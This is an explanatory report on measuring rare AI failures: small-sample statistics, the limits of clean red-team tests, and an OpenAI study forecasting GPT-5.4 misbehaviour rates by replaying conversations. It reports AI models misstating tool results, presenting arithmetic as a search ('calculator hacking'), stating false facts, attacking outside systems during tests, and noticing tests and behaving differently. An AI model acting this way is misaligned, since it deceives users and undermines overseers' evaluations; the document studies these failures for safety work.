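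The record of attacks on outsiders by agents under test is similarly small. There are five known cases, all in 2026: one by OpenAI's agents, three by Anthropic's models and one during a test at AISI. If laboratories ran as many of these tests in 2026 as in the earlier period, and the failure rate per test didn't change, the chance that all five would fall in 2026 is 0.031. If Anthropic's three break-ins count as one failure because they all came from misconfigured tests, the total is three and the chance is 0.125. If laboratories also ran four times as many tests in 2026 as in the earlier period, it is 0.51. Only the laboratories know how much testing they did, so the public record can't settle which of these numbers is closest.

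### How many failures it takes to detect a doubling

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change. Analysts usually want at least 80%. Suppose exposure is the same in both periods but the risk doubles in the second, so the expected number of failures rises from m to 2m.

It is easiest to compare the square roots of the two counts, because the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half whatever its average. The expected difference between the square roots is

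√(2m) − √m = 0.414√m,

and its standard deviation is √(1/4 + 1/4), or 0.707. To pass a one-sided 5% test, the observed difference must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above zero. For it to pass 80% of the time, the expected difference must be another 0.842 standard deviations higher. So

0.414√m = (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.707 = 1.758,

which gives m = 18. The analyst needs about 18 failures before the change and 36 after it. An exact test needs slightly more.

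Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets nearly the same answer by simulation. Detecting a difference to the same standard takes 3,679 prompts per model when one model fails on 0.5% of prompts and the other on 1%. The expected numbers of failures are then about 18 and 37.

The same calculation for other changes gives:

| True risk ratio | Failures needed before | Failures needed after |
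|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 61 | 92 |
| 2 | 18 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |

The last row is only rough, because the approximation is poor for very small counts. But the table shows that a short record can reveal a fivefold rise and will probably miss a rise of 50%. The sceptical argument is therefore much weaker against claims of an enormous change. It is also weak against the count of incidents on X, which rose from 65 to 319, because that record has plenty of events. The dispute there is over what the count measures.

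An agent that fails once in 10 million tasks and performs 1 million tasks a month would take 15 years to fail 18 times. A longer or busier later period helps only up to a point. Even if analysts knew the later failure rate perfectly, they would need an expected nine or ten failures in the earlier period to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and they can't go back and collect more. If a kind of failure had hardly ever happened before 2026, analysts can learn its current rate by waiting, but they may never be able to tell whether that rate has doubled.

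### The most that a clean test can prove

A developer might hope to avoid this problem by testing models before release. Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, calculates how much such tests can prove. The "evidential ceiling" of a test is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, given a limit on how much testing anyone can afford. Suppose that a model's failure rate is either 1 in 1,000 or half that. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean test is at the higher rate with how probable it is at the lower one:

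[(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^n.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with the higher failure rate would pass all of them 59% of the time, and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. A ratio of 1 would mean that the test gave no evidence. Someone who started out thinking the two rates were equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 44% after a clean test.

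The ratio gets closer to 1 as failures get rarer. To shift the odds between a rate p and half that rate by a factor of two, a clean test needs about 1.4/p prompts. Kaur gives 100,000 independent trials as an example of the most that anyone could run. A clean test of that size can shift the odds twofold only if p is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. For failures that occur once in 10 million prompts, the test would need 14 million prompts.

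The same formula shows that testing is useful for common failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, only 458 prompts without a failure are needed to shift the odds tenfold, and a run of AdvBench with no failures is stronger evidence than a run with one.

A single rare failure is also weaker evidence than people tend to think. One unprecedented failure in an incident record can at most double the odds that the risk has doubled rather than stayed the same, because the failure would have been at least half as likely at the old risk.

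Kaur's limit assumes that trials are independent and that the rule for what counts as a failure is fixed. If a test uses groups of 25 similar prompts and results within each group have a correlation of just 0.1, then 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, which lowers the limit. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers as failures can avoid the limit because it raises the rate being tested.

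A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones can also overcome the shortage of recorded failures. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team of experts would make an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team tries and gets no failure, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Matching that single attempt would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team could also make safe models fail 90% of the time, getting no failure wouldn't change the odds. To estimate the 90% figure for unsafe models, a developer would have to try the team on a model known to be unsafe, and the result wouldn't apply to a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

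Jones and colleagues' forecasts also avoid the limit, because they don't require any actual failures. Kaur's result is therefore a strong argument against relying on passed tests as evidence about rare failures, but not against every kind of testing. However, an expert team's success rate doesn't show how often the failure would occur in ordinary use, which we would need to know to support a claim that the risk changed.

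### A trend in a climate that wasn't changing

Small samples make it hard to detect real changes. They can also produce convincing trends with the wrong cause, as Sherman, Huybers and Tziperman (2025) showed in *On the Attribution of Weather Events to Climate Change*. They examined a method used by World Weather Attribution, a group that publishes rapid studies after heatwaves, floods and droughts. The group fits an extreme value distribution to a local weather record and lets the centre of the distribution, μ, move with the global mean temperature, T:

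μ = μ₀ + αT.

If α is 2, local extremes get 2 °C hotter for each degree of global warming. The analyst then puts the temperatures of 1900 and 2020 into the formula and compares the event's probability in the two years.

Sherman and colleagues applied this to an 1,800-year simulation in which greenhouse gases, volcanic activity and all other outside influences stayed at their 1850 levels. They cut it into 18 segments, each about as long as a real weather record. Since nothing was driving the climate to change, α should not have shown any human influence. But for heat in southeastern Australia, essentially all the segments gave a large positive α, with a median of 4.9. The median was 1.1 for Siberian heat and close to zero for drought in Madagascar.

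The likely cause in Australia is natural variation such as El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. It can make Australian heatwaves much hotter and the whole planet slightly warmer at the same time. If an El Niño adds 1 °C to the heatwaves and 0.2 °C to the global average, the formula attributes 5 °C of local heat to each degree of global warming. The group smooths the global temperature over four years to reduce this effect, but that apparently doesn't remove it.

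Sherman and colleagues don't report how many of the 18 segments would have led to a statistically significant attribution, so this isn't a false-alarm rate in the usual sense. They also tested only one part of the group's procedure, which also requires evidence from several climate models. In simulations that included human influence, the median α for Australia was only 0.4. The result shows that researchers using the formula can mistake natural variation for human influence. Sherman and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence against a link between global warming and local extremes.

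An index of AI capability could mislead an analyst in the same way, since capability has grown together with use. To guard against this, the analyst can copy the simulated-climate test by generating artificial incident records with a constant failure rate per task, adding realistic growth in use and bursts of reporting, and checking how often the method indicates a rise in risk.

### The failure that prompted the question

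When people ask whether a type of failure has become more likely, they usually ask because one has just happened. That failure was certain to be in the data, so it can't count as evidence of an increase. In the record with no failures before and five after, the first of the five may be the reason anyone started counting. Without it, the other four give a p-value of (1/2)^4, or 0.0625, which no longer passes the 5% test.

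A single extreme event can change the result. During the Siberian heatwave of 2020, a weather station in Verkhoyansk recorded 38 °C in June. Sherman and colleagues analyzed almost a century of records from the station and found that α differed significantly from zero only if they included that reading.

Leaving the event out also biases the estimate, because removing the largest value from a record makes large values look rarer than they are. An analyst can report the result with and without the event, or do as Diffenbaugh did and count only events at places and in years chosen without regard to any particular event.

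The choice of which failure to test can also introduce selection bias. If analysts follow 20 independent kinds of failure and none has become more likely, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant increase at the 5% level, and newspapers will report that one. Placing the boundary between "before" and "after" just before the first known failure creates a similar problem, because it guarantees that the earlier period contains no known failures.

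More data would reduce these problems, but it wouldn't answer a more radical objection from climate science. In *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?*, Pielke accepts that scientists can detect and explain changes in weather statistics but denies that they can identify the cause of a single event. He compares this to baseball, where a change in a player's batting average doesn't cause home runs. The objection is weaker for AI because an agent leaves a record of what it did. METR, for example, could read the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the attack on Hugging Face. But knowing how one attack happened doesn't show whether attacks have become more likely.

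### What pooling adds

Opponents of the sceptical view reply that analysts can use more of the record than the count of one rare failure. The simplest way is to pool related kinds of failure. Suppose there are six kinds, each with an expected three cases before a change and six after. An analyst who looks at each kind separately will probably miss all six increases. The pooled count has an expected 18 cases before and 36 after, enough to detect a doubling 80% of the time.

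Sherman and colleagues show how much pooling can narrow an estimate. From one simulated record of Siberian heat, they could say only that α was between 1 and 4. With ten records, they could narrow that range to between 2 and 3. The records came from runs of the same climate model with slightly different starting conditions, so the true effect was the same in each.

AI failures come with no such guarantee. If two of the six kinds became four times as likely and the other four didn't change, the expected total would also rise from 18 to 36. The pooled risk ratio would be 2, although no kind of failure had exactly doubled in likelihood. That might be enough for a regulator who wants to know how much harm to expect, but it wouldn't justify a claim about any one of the six kinds.

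Pooling also assumes that the failures are independent. If one faulty update causes all five failures, the chance that they all fall in the later period is 50%, not 3.1%.

Kinds of failure with no recorded cases need special care, because the zeros may come from poor records. *Measuring the impact of zero-cases studies in evidence synthesis practice* proposes adding up to three imaginary cases to each arm of a medical study that found none and checking whether the conclusion survives. The limit of three comes from the rule of three. Adding three earlier cases to a record of none before and five after raises the chance from 0.031 to 0.36.

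### What near misses add

Another reply is to count near misses, such as when an agent tries to delete a database but lacks permission. If agents issue 20 dangerous commands for every one that succeeds, an analyst could collect 18 events in 9 million tasks instead of 180 million. Kaur's stricter scoring rule works the same way.

This assumes that the share of dangerous commands that get through stays the same. Suppose that dangerous commands rise from 20 to 22 per 10 million tasks while the share that gets through rises from one in 20 to one in 10, perhaps because users have given agents more permissions. Near misses and failures together have risen by 10%, but failures alone have more than doubled, from 1 to 2.2 per 10 million tasks. The error can also go the other way. A developer that adds a safeguard to block more commands may record more near misses while its customers suffer fewer failures.

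The same choice of which events to include arises in extreme value statistics. A low threshold includes more events, but they may not follow the same pattern as the extremes, while a high threshold leaves too few events for a stable estimate. For the Madagascar drought of 2019 to 2021, World Weather Attribution used the driest fifth of two-year averages since 1951. Sherman and colleagues consider the resulting 14 data points too few for a meaningful attribution, since the distribution has four parameters. A developer can test whether near misses are a good substitute for failures by checking whether they predicted past failures, but this also requires some failures on record.

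### What priors add

A third reply is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. A Bayesian analyst assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before seeing the new data, which is called a prior, and then updates it with the data. For the new dye, Winkler and colleagues assumed that the reaction rate was probably similar to the old dye's. Their prior had an average of 0.15% and gave a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper bound was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

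That is a sixteenfold improvement with no extra patients, so it must have come from the prior. The average estimate also fell from 0.15% to 0.022%, about a seventh of the old dye's rate, although a dye as dangerous as the old one would have produced the same clean record 78% of the time. This happened because the prior gave a high probability to rates very close to zero, and the clean record then ruled out most of the rest. Another analyst could choose a prior with the same average but a different shape and get a noticeably different answer.

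No choice of prior is neutral. Winkler and colleagues compared several priors that statisticians call "noninformative" because they are supposed to add no information. For the same 167 patients, these priors gave upper bounds ranging from almost zero to 1.8%.

Using the most pessimistic bound can make a danger look less likely, as the researchers learned when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives. When the researchers used the rule of three's upper bound as the false-positive rate, they calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. When they instead updated a prior based on expert advice with the 13,000 results and used the average of the updated estimate, the chance was 5.3%.

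The same thing happens with a risk ratio, where a high estimate of the old risk makes the increase look small. Suppose an old model had no failures in 1 million tasks and a new one had five in 1 million. An analyst who cautiously assumes that the old rate was at its upper bound of three in a million gets a ratio of only 1.7.

Priors are most useful for showing why people disagree. If exposure was equal in both periods, a record of no failures before and five after multiplies the odds that the risk doubled, rather than stayed the same, by (4/3)^5, or about 4.2. If exposure grew fourfold, the same record multiplies those odds by only about 1.7.

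| Probability of a doubling before seeing the record | After it, equal exposure | After it, 4 times the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 16% |
| 50% | 81% | 63% |

Two people who agree about every recorded failure can still reach very different conclusions because their initial beliefs were very different. Better exposure data would change both their conclusions more than further argument about statistics.

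### A test that finds no change

The sceptics are right that a handful of failures can't prove a modest rise in risk per task, but some people wrongly treat the lack of proof as reassurance. If the risk doubled, and the expected number of failures rose from two to four, the exact form of the test used above would detect the change only about 9% of the time. An analyst would report no significant change the other 91% of the time, compared with at least 95% of the time if the risk had stayed the same. Because these percentages are so close, a finding of no significant change is almost no evidence that the risk stayed the same.

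The few tests that find a change will overestimate it. With so few failures, a record passes the test only if it is very lopsided, such as no failures before and five after, or one before and seven after. Almost every record that passes will therefore give an estimated risk ratio of 3 or more, when the true ratio is 2.

How much evidence to demand depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one. If the regulator starts from even odds, the developer needs a test that shifts them by a factor of 100. If the test has to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate, it takes about 92,000 prompts without a failure. The regulator could therefore refuse to approve the model without proof that the risk had risen. Five failures with unknown exposure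 are not enough for a newspaper to report that AI has become more dangerous, because that claim has to meet a different standard.

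## Whether forecast failure rates matched those seen after release

A forecast made before release can be more useful to a regulator than a test that finds no failures, but only if such forecasts are usually accurate. The fullest check so far is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It forecast how often a new ChatGPT model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then measured how often the model did. The observed rates ran from about 2 to 320 per 100,000 replies, so these failures are uncommon but far from unprecedented.

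### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on machine-written queries, which may not resemble what people ask. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, starts from real conversations. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then grades each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. If it flags 20 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast for hate is 20 per 100,000. After release, the researchers sample real conversations with the new model and grade them with the same instructions.

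Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the failure rate when model X replies to conversations that people had with model Y, and r(X) for the failure rate in X's own use. They forecast that r(X) will equal r(X → Y). This will be right if people bring the same kinds of conversation to X as they did to Y, and if X behaves the same way in the simulation as in the product. The method generates only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out what the user would have said next. They tried longer simulations early on and found no meaningful improvement.

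Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If the grader wrongly flags 30 of every 100,000 harmless replies, the forecast and the later count will both be about 30 per 100,000, even if neither model misbehaves. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but the results are still rates of flagged replies, which may differ from the rates of actual misbehavior.

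The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of the 20 categories are content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes, as the researchers calculated the equivalent figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

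### Three hypotheses, registered twice

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 test, which means that they put their forecasts and their method of analysis on record before looking at the outcomes. They had three hypotheses:

1. The simulation would forecast better than assuming that every rate stays where it was under GPT-5.2.
2. It would forecast better than OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests.
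3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies.

The Challenging Prompts are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so models fail on them much more often than in ordinary use. To turn test results into forecasts, the researchers plotted the logarithm of the real failure rate against the logarithm of the test failure rate for the three earlier models. They then fitted a line for each category, using only three points, which is very few. For extremism, none of the three models failed the test, and the resulting forecast was 0.1 per 100,000, compared with an observed rate of 4.6.

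The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, which they say was before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 had been in use for weeks. The main results use the April forecasts. The paper says nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, but outsiders can't verify this because OpenAI held the data throughout.

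One forecast was certainly public in early March. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with the company's harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because ChatGPT has other safeguards besides the model's training. The revised forecast in April was 36.5 per 100,000, but the rate in real traffic was 63.4, so the revision made this forecast less accurate.

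### Which forecasts came true

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Remarking in its reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
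| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecasts in the first three rows are impressive. The rate of false claims about tools tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The largest error is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while presenting this as a search. The forecast implied that the problem would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and the observed rate was 21 times the forecast.

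Across all 60 combinations of category and model, including the retrospective ones, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate, but that the largest errors can be roughly ten times bigger than that.

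The simulation was also good at forecasting whether a rate would rise or fall. Nine categories have an equivalent in the Challenging Prompts, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the 13 concern extremism, where the Challenging Prompts recorded no failures for any model and so indicated no direction. Williams and colleagues count these three as wrong answers. Without them, the simulation got nine of ten right and the Challenging Prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the Challenging Prompts did slightly better, with nine right against eight. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the blind GPT-5.4 test, and the simulation got all four right.

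It is easier to forecast whether a failure rate will rise or fall than by how much. Dividing the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 by the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 gives a forecast of the risk ratio between the two models. For violent wrongdoing, the forecast ratio was 0.61 and the observed ratio was 0.64. For hate, they were 1.8 and 2.2. For extremism, they were 1.6 and 5.6, although the observed rate for GPT-5.2 was so low that it must be based on very few cases.

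The first hypothesis failed. The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three. Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation came closer than "no change" in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine.

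They emphasise the 11 categories with large changes because a developer most needs to know about those. But dividing the categories this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of "no change" is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5 wherever the rate changed by at least 1.5. The developer also can't know in advance which categories will change, so it can't trust the simulation only for those.

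### What the scoring rule rewards

To compare two sets of forecasts, the researchers needed a single score for each. They used the negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast rate p and an observed rate f, the score per reply is

−[f ln p + (1 − f) ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. This is a "proper" scoring rule, because forecasters get the best score on average by stating the rate they really expect. Kupiec's test for banks uses the same likelihood, but asks whether one forecast is acceptable instead of which of two is better.

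A perfect forecast still gets a score above zero, so it helps to subtract that minimum. For small rates, what remains is very nearly

penalty = f ln(f / p) − f + p.

With rates expressed per 100,000, the penalty for the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking is 73 points. The forecast for false statements of fact was only 2.5 times too low, but its penalty is 105 points because the behaviour is common. The forecast for extremism was 3.5 times too low, and its penalty is only 2.5 points. The rule weights each category by how often the failure happens. That makes sense for predicting the total number of bad replies, but it is nearly backwards for someone worried about rare failures, since a method could be useless for the rarest categories and still get the best score.

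The penalty is also larger for a forecast that is too high than for one that is too low by the same factor. If the true rate is f, the penalty is 0.31f for a forecast of double that rate and 0.19f for a forecast of half. A forecast 20 times too high receives about eight times the penalty of one 20 times too low. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, though, a forecast that is too low is usually the more worrying error.

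Williams and colleagues say they care more about relative error than absolute error, so for most of their descriptions they use a simpler measure, the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller. This treats rare and common failures alike, and overestimates and underestimates alike. The ratio breaks down when a count is zero, so they first add half a case to each count. For the formal tests they use the likelihood instead, because it matches how the data were sampled.

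The weighting had a large effect on the result for the first hypothesis. Three of the 20 categories largely determine the total. "No change" did much better than the simulation on false statements of fact and calculator hacking, while the simulation did much better on false claims about tools. The differences in the other 17 categories nearly cancel out.

The researchers calculated the p-value by taking the difference in score between the two methods for each category and supposing that chance had decided which method won it. With 20 categories there are about a million combinations of winners, and the p-value is the share of them that favour the simulation at least as much as the real result did. Three categories carry nearly all the weight, so this is almost a test with three observations. Even if the simulation had won all three and the rest had balanced out, the p-value would have been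 about 0.06. The failure of the first hypothesis is therefore weak evidence that simulation is no better than assuming no change.

The outcome also depended on one number. The April registration gave the GPT-5.2 rate for false statements of fact as 74 per 100,000, but the correct figure was 267.7. The mistake made "no change" look like a terrible forecast for that category, at 226 points instead of 5. The researchers found it after seeing the results, along with an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and corrected both, although each correction weakened their case. Williams and colleagues report the results at each stage:

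| Forecasts | Better than "no change" | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, errors corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The second hypothesis passes the usual 5% threshold in the last row, but Williams and colleagues caution against treating this as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones registered before release, did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin.

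### How a correlation of 0.91 can hide a 21-fold miss

A correlation shows whether the categories with high forecasts also had high rates. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In the GPT-5.4 data, for example, ChatGPT stated false facts about 150 times as often as it remarked on being tested. So anyone who knew roughly which behaviours were common would get a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model.

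On a logarithmic scale, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the published GPT-5.4 rates. A forecast of no change from the GPT-5.2 rates has a correlation of 0.87. The typical error is about a factor of 1.5 for both. The simulation was within a factor of two of the published rate in 15 of the 20 categories, and the no-change forecast was in 13.

One large error among many points has little effect on a correlation. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, but leaving it out would raise the correlation for GPT-5.4 only from 0.88 to 0.95. If the forecasts for every category had been too low by the same factor, even ten, the correlation would have been the same.

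A correlation of 0.91 therefore shows that the simulation roughly predicts the general level of each behaviour. Better evidence that it can forecast change comes from cases where a rate changed a lot and the forecast changed with it, as with false claims about tools.

### Dividing the error between software and conversations

A forecast can fail because people used the new model differently, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that people had actually had with it. The whole error is then the product of two parts:

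r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

In the first bracket, the model and the software are the same and only the conversations differ. In the second, the conversations come from the same period, and the remaining difference is between the simulation and the real product. The Basle Committee has a similar pair of tests for banks, one using actual holdings and the other using frozen holdings.

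Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the product's conditions. With a perfect copy of those conditions, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 replies but occurred at 35.2, so the simulation accounts for a factor of at least eight. Sampling chance doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI's stated limit of detection suggests that it simulated about 200,000 replies, which would have included about 70 cases at the observed rate, while the forecast corresponds to three or four.

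The researchers suspect that the forecast missed mainly because they used different software from what serves ChatGPT, a difference they say they have since fixed. If they are right, future forecasts should be much better. But this would have to be tested on a later release, since they proposed the explanation after the miss.

The small effect of the conversations is encouraging, because developers can improve their software but can't control what people ask. It may not last, since the models in the study came out within about seven months of each other and did much the same job. Williams and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also found that failure rates drift from week to week under a single model, and suggest sampling the most recent conversations.

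### No new misbehaviour above one in 35,000

The researchers' third hypothesis was that an automated audit of the GPT-5.4 conversations after release would find no new kinds of misalignment outside the 20 categories. The audit found none.

They chose the threshold to match what the audit could plausibly detect. They assumed the audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 replies. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times, and the chance of its appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. They also assumed there were no more than ten new behaviours, so the chance that the audit missed any behaviour at least that common is at most 5%.

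The result doesn't rule out behaviours rarer than the threshold. GPT-5.4 remarked on being tested in 2.2 of 100,000 replies, which is below the threshold, so the audit could have missed a new behaviour that occurred at the same rate. By the same reasoning, lowering the threshold to one in 10 million would take 200 million graded replies.

The audit also searched real traffic, so its result doesn't show that a simulation would reveal new behaviour before release. The only evidence for that comes from calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulation of that release, and it detected the behaviour. They call this evidence limited. It was also an easy case, because they already knew about calculator hacking, and its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any form of misalignment in the whole study.

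### Signs that the models recognised a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which would make forecasts based on those tests unreliable. In a post on models' reasoning about oversight, OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

Replayed conversations seem to avoid most of this problem. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 many transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched its written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others will check or grade its work.

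| Share of GPT-5.2 transcripts | Real use | Simulation | Older alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | nearly 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

Most of the real transcripts that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. The older tests were often recognizable by their format, such as a request for a file called solution.py.

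All three rates are slightly lower in the simulation than in real use. A reply under the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to remark on being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and such events apparently happened less often in the simulation. That would fit the finding that the simulation's main flaw was how poorly it reproduced the product's technical conditions. It also means that a model's failure to notice a test doesn't show that the test is realistic in the ways that affect the model's failure rate.

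### A repetition with public conversations

Outsiders can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real traffic in 19 categories.

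Forecasts based on WildChat were less accurate than those based on recent private conversations, but still useful. Their correlation with real rates was 0.65, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the three models that Williams and colleagues studied, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

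The forecasts were worst for behaviour related to agents' work, such as false claims about tools or finished tasks. Errors in the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most closely connected to agents were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This is unsurprising given that two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample have at most two messages from the user, and 3% are only a greeting.

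An outside auditor would also lack the models' private reasoning, which the graders use to judge dishonesty. In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, the average error for the misalignment categories was a factor of 2.5 with this reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

This shows that outsiders could use the method, but it isn't an independent replication. Sheahan and Carroll both worked on the original study, and only OpenAI could supply the real rates for comparison. No outside group appears to have repeated the test, and no other developer appears to have published a similar one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 again used real conversations to estimate rates of disallowed content before release, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a comparison with the rates after release.

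### The traffic that the study left out

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and OpenAI's own employees. The scored forecasts therefore cover hardly any of the settings in which an agent could delete a database or break into another company's servers.

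Agents are also much harder to simulate. One coding task can involve hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and websites that may have changed since. Running the new model on live systems would risk causing the damage that the developer wants to forecast. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had another language model simulate the commands' results. That model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past results and a read-only connection to network services.

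To test realism, they showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated ending to the same session. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had all four aids. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it also misbehaved at close to the real rates. These results test the simulator rather than a forecast. The researchers did forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories of internal coding work, but their paper doesn't include the actual rates.

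### From one in 100,000 to one in 10 million

OpenAI puts the method's lower limit at one failure in 200,000 messages for experiments of this size. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of 1 million. They suggest estimating such risks with a method such as Angell and colleagues' importance sampling.

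That could produce a forecast, but this study has too little real traffic to test it. In 700,000 replies, a failure with a rate of one in 10 million would be expected 0.07 times. If the forecast were 20 times too low, like the one for calculator hacking, the expected count would be 1.4, and the chance of seeing no failures would still be one in four. A developer would have to grade tens of millions of replies to test its forecast. Grading that many with a powerful model is expensive, and at such low rates even a very accurate grader would produce more false alarms than real cases.

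Without direct tests, the case for trusting forecasts of rarer failures is that the same method worked for common ones. One result seems to support this. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from four developers by how often a judge found any fault in their replies to WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models through invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings were almost identical. Perhaps models that commit fewer everyday faults are also less likely to fail badly. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults too, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about serious failures.

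The errors in the GPT-5.4 test are a reason for caution, because the worst one involved a tool, and severe failures by agents nearly always involve tools. The Hugging Face attack also took place during a hacking test, so no sample of ChatGPT conversations would have contained anything like it. A developer could allow for such errors by adding a safety margin to its forecasts. Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 missed by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low, which suggests that the margin should raise the forecasts.

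## Why forecasts of rare failures can come out too low

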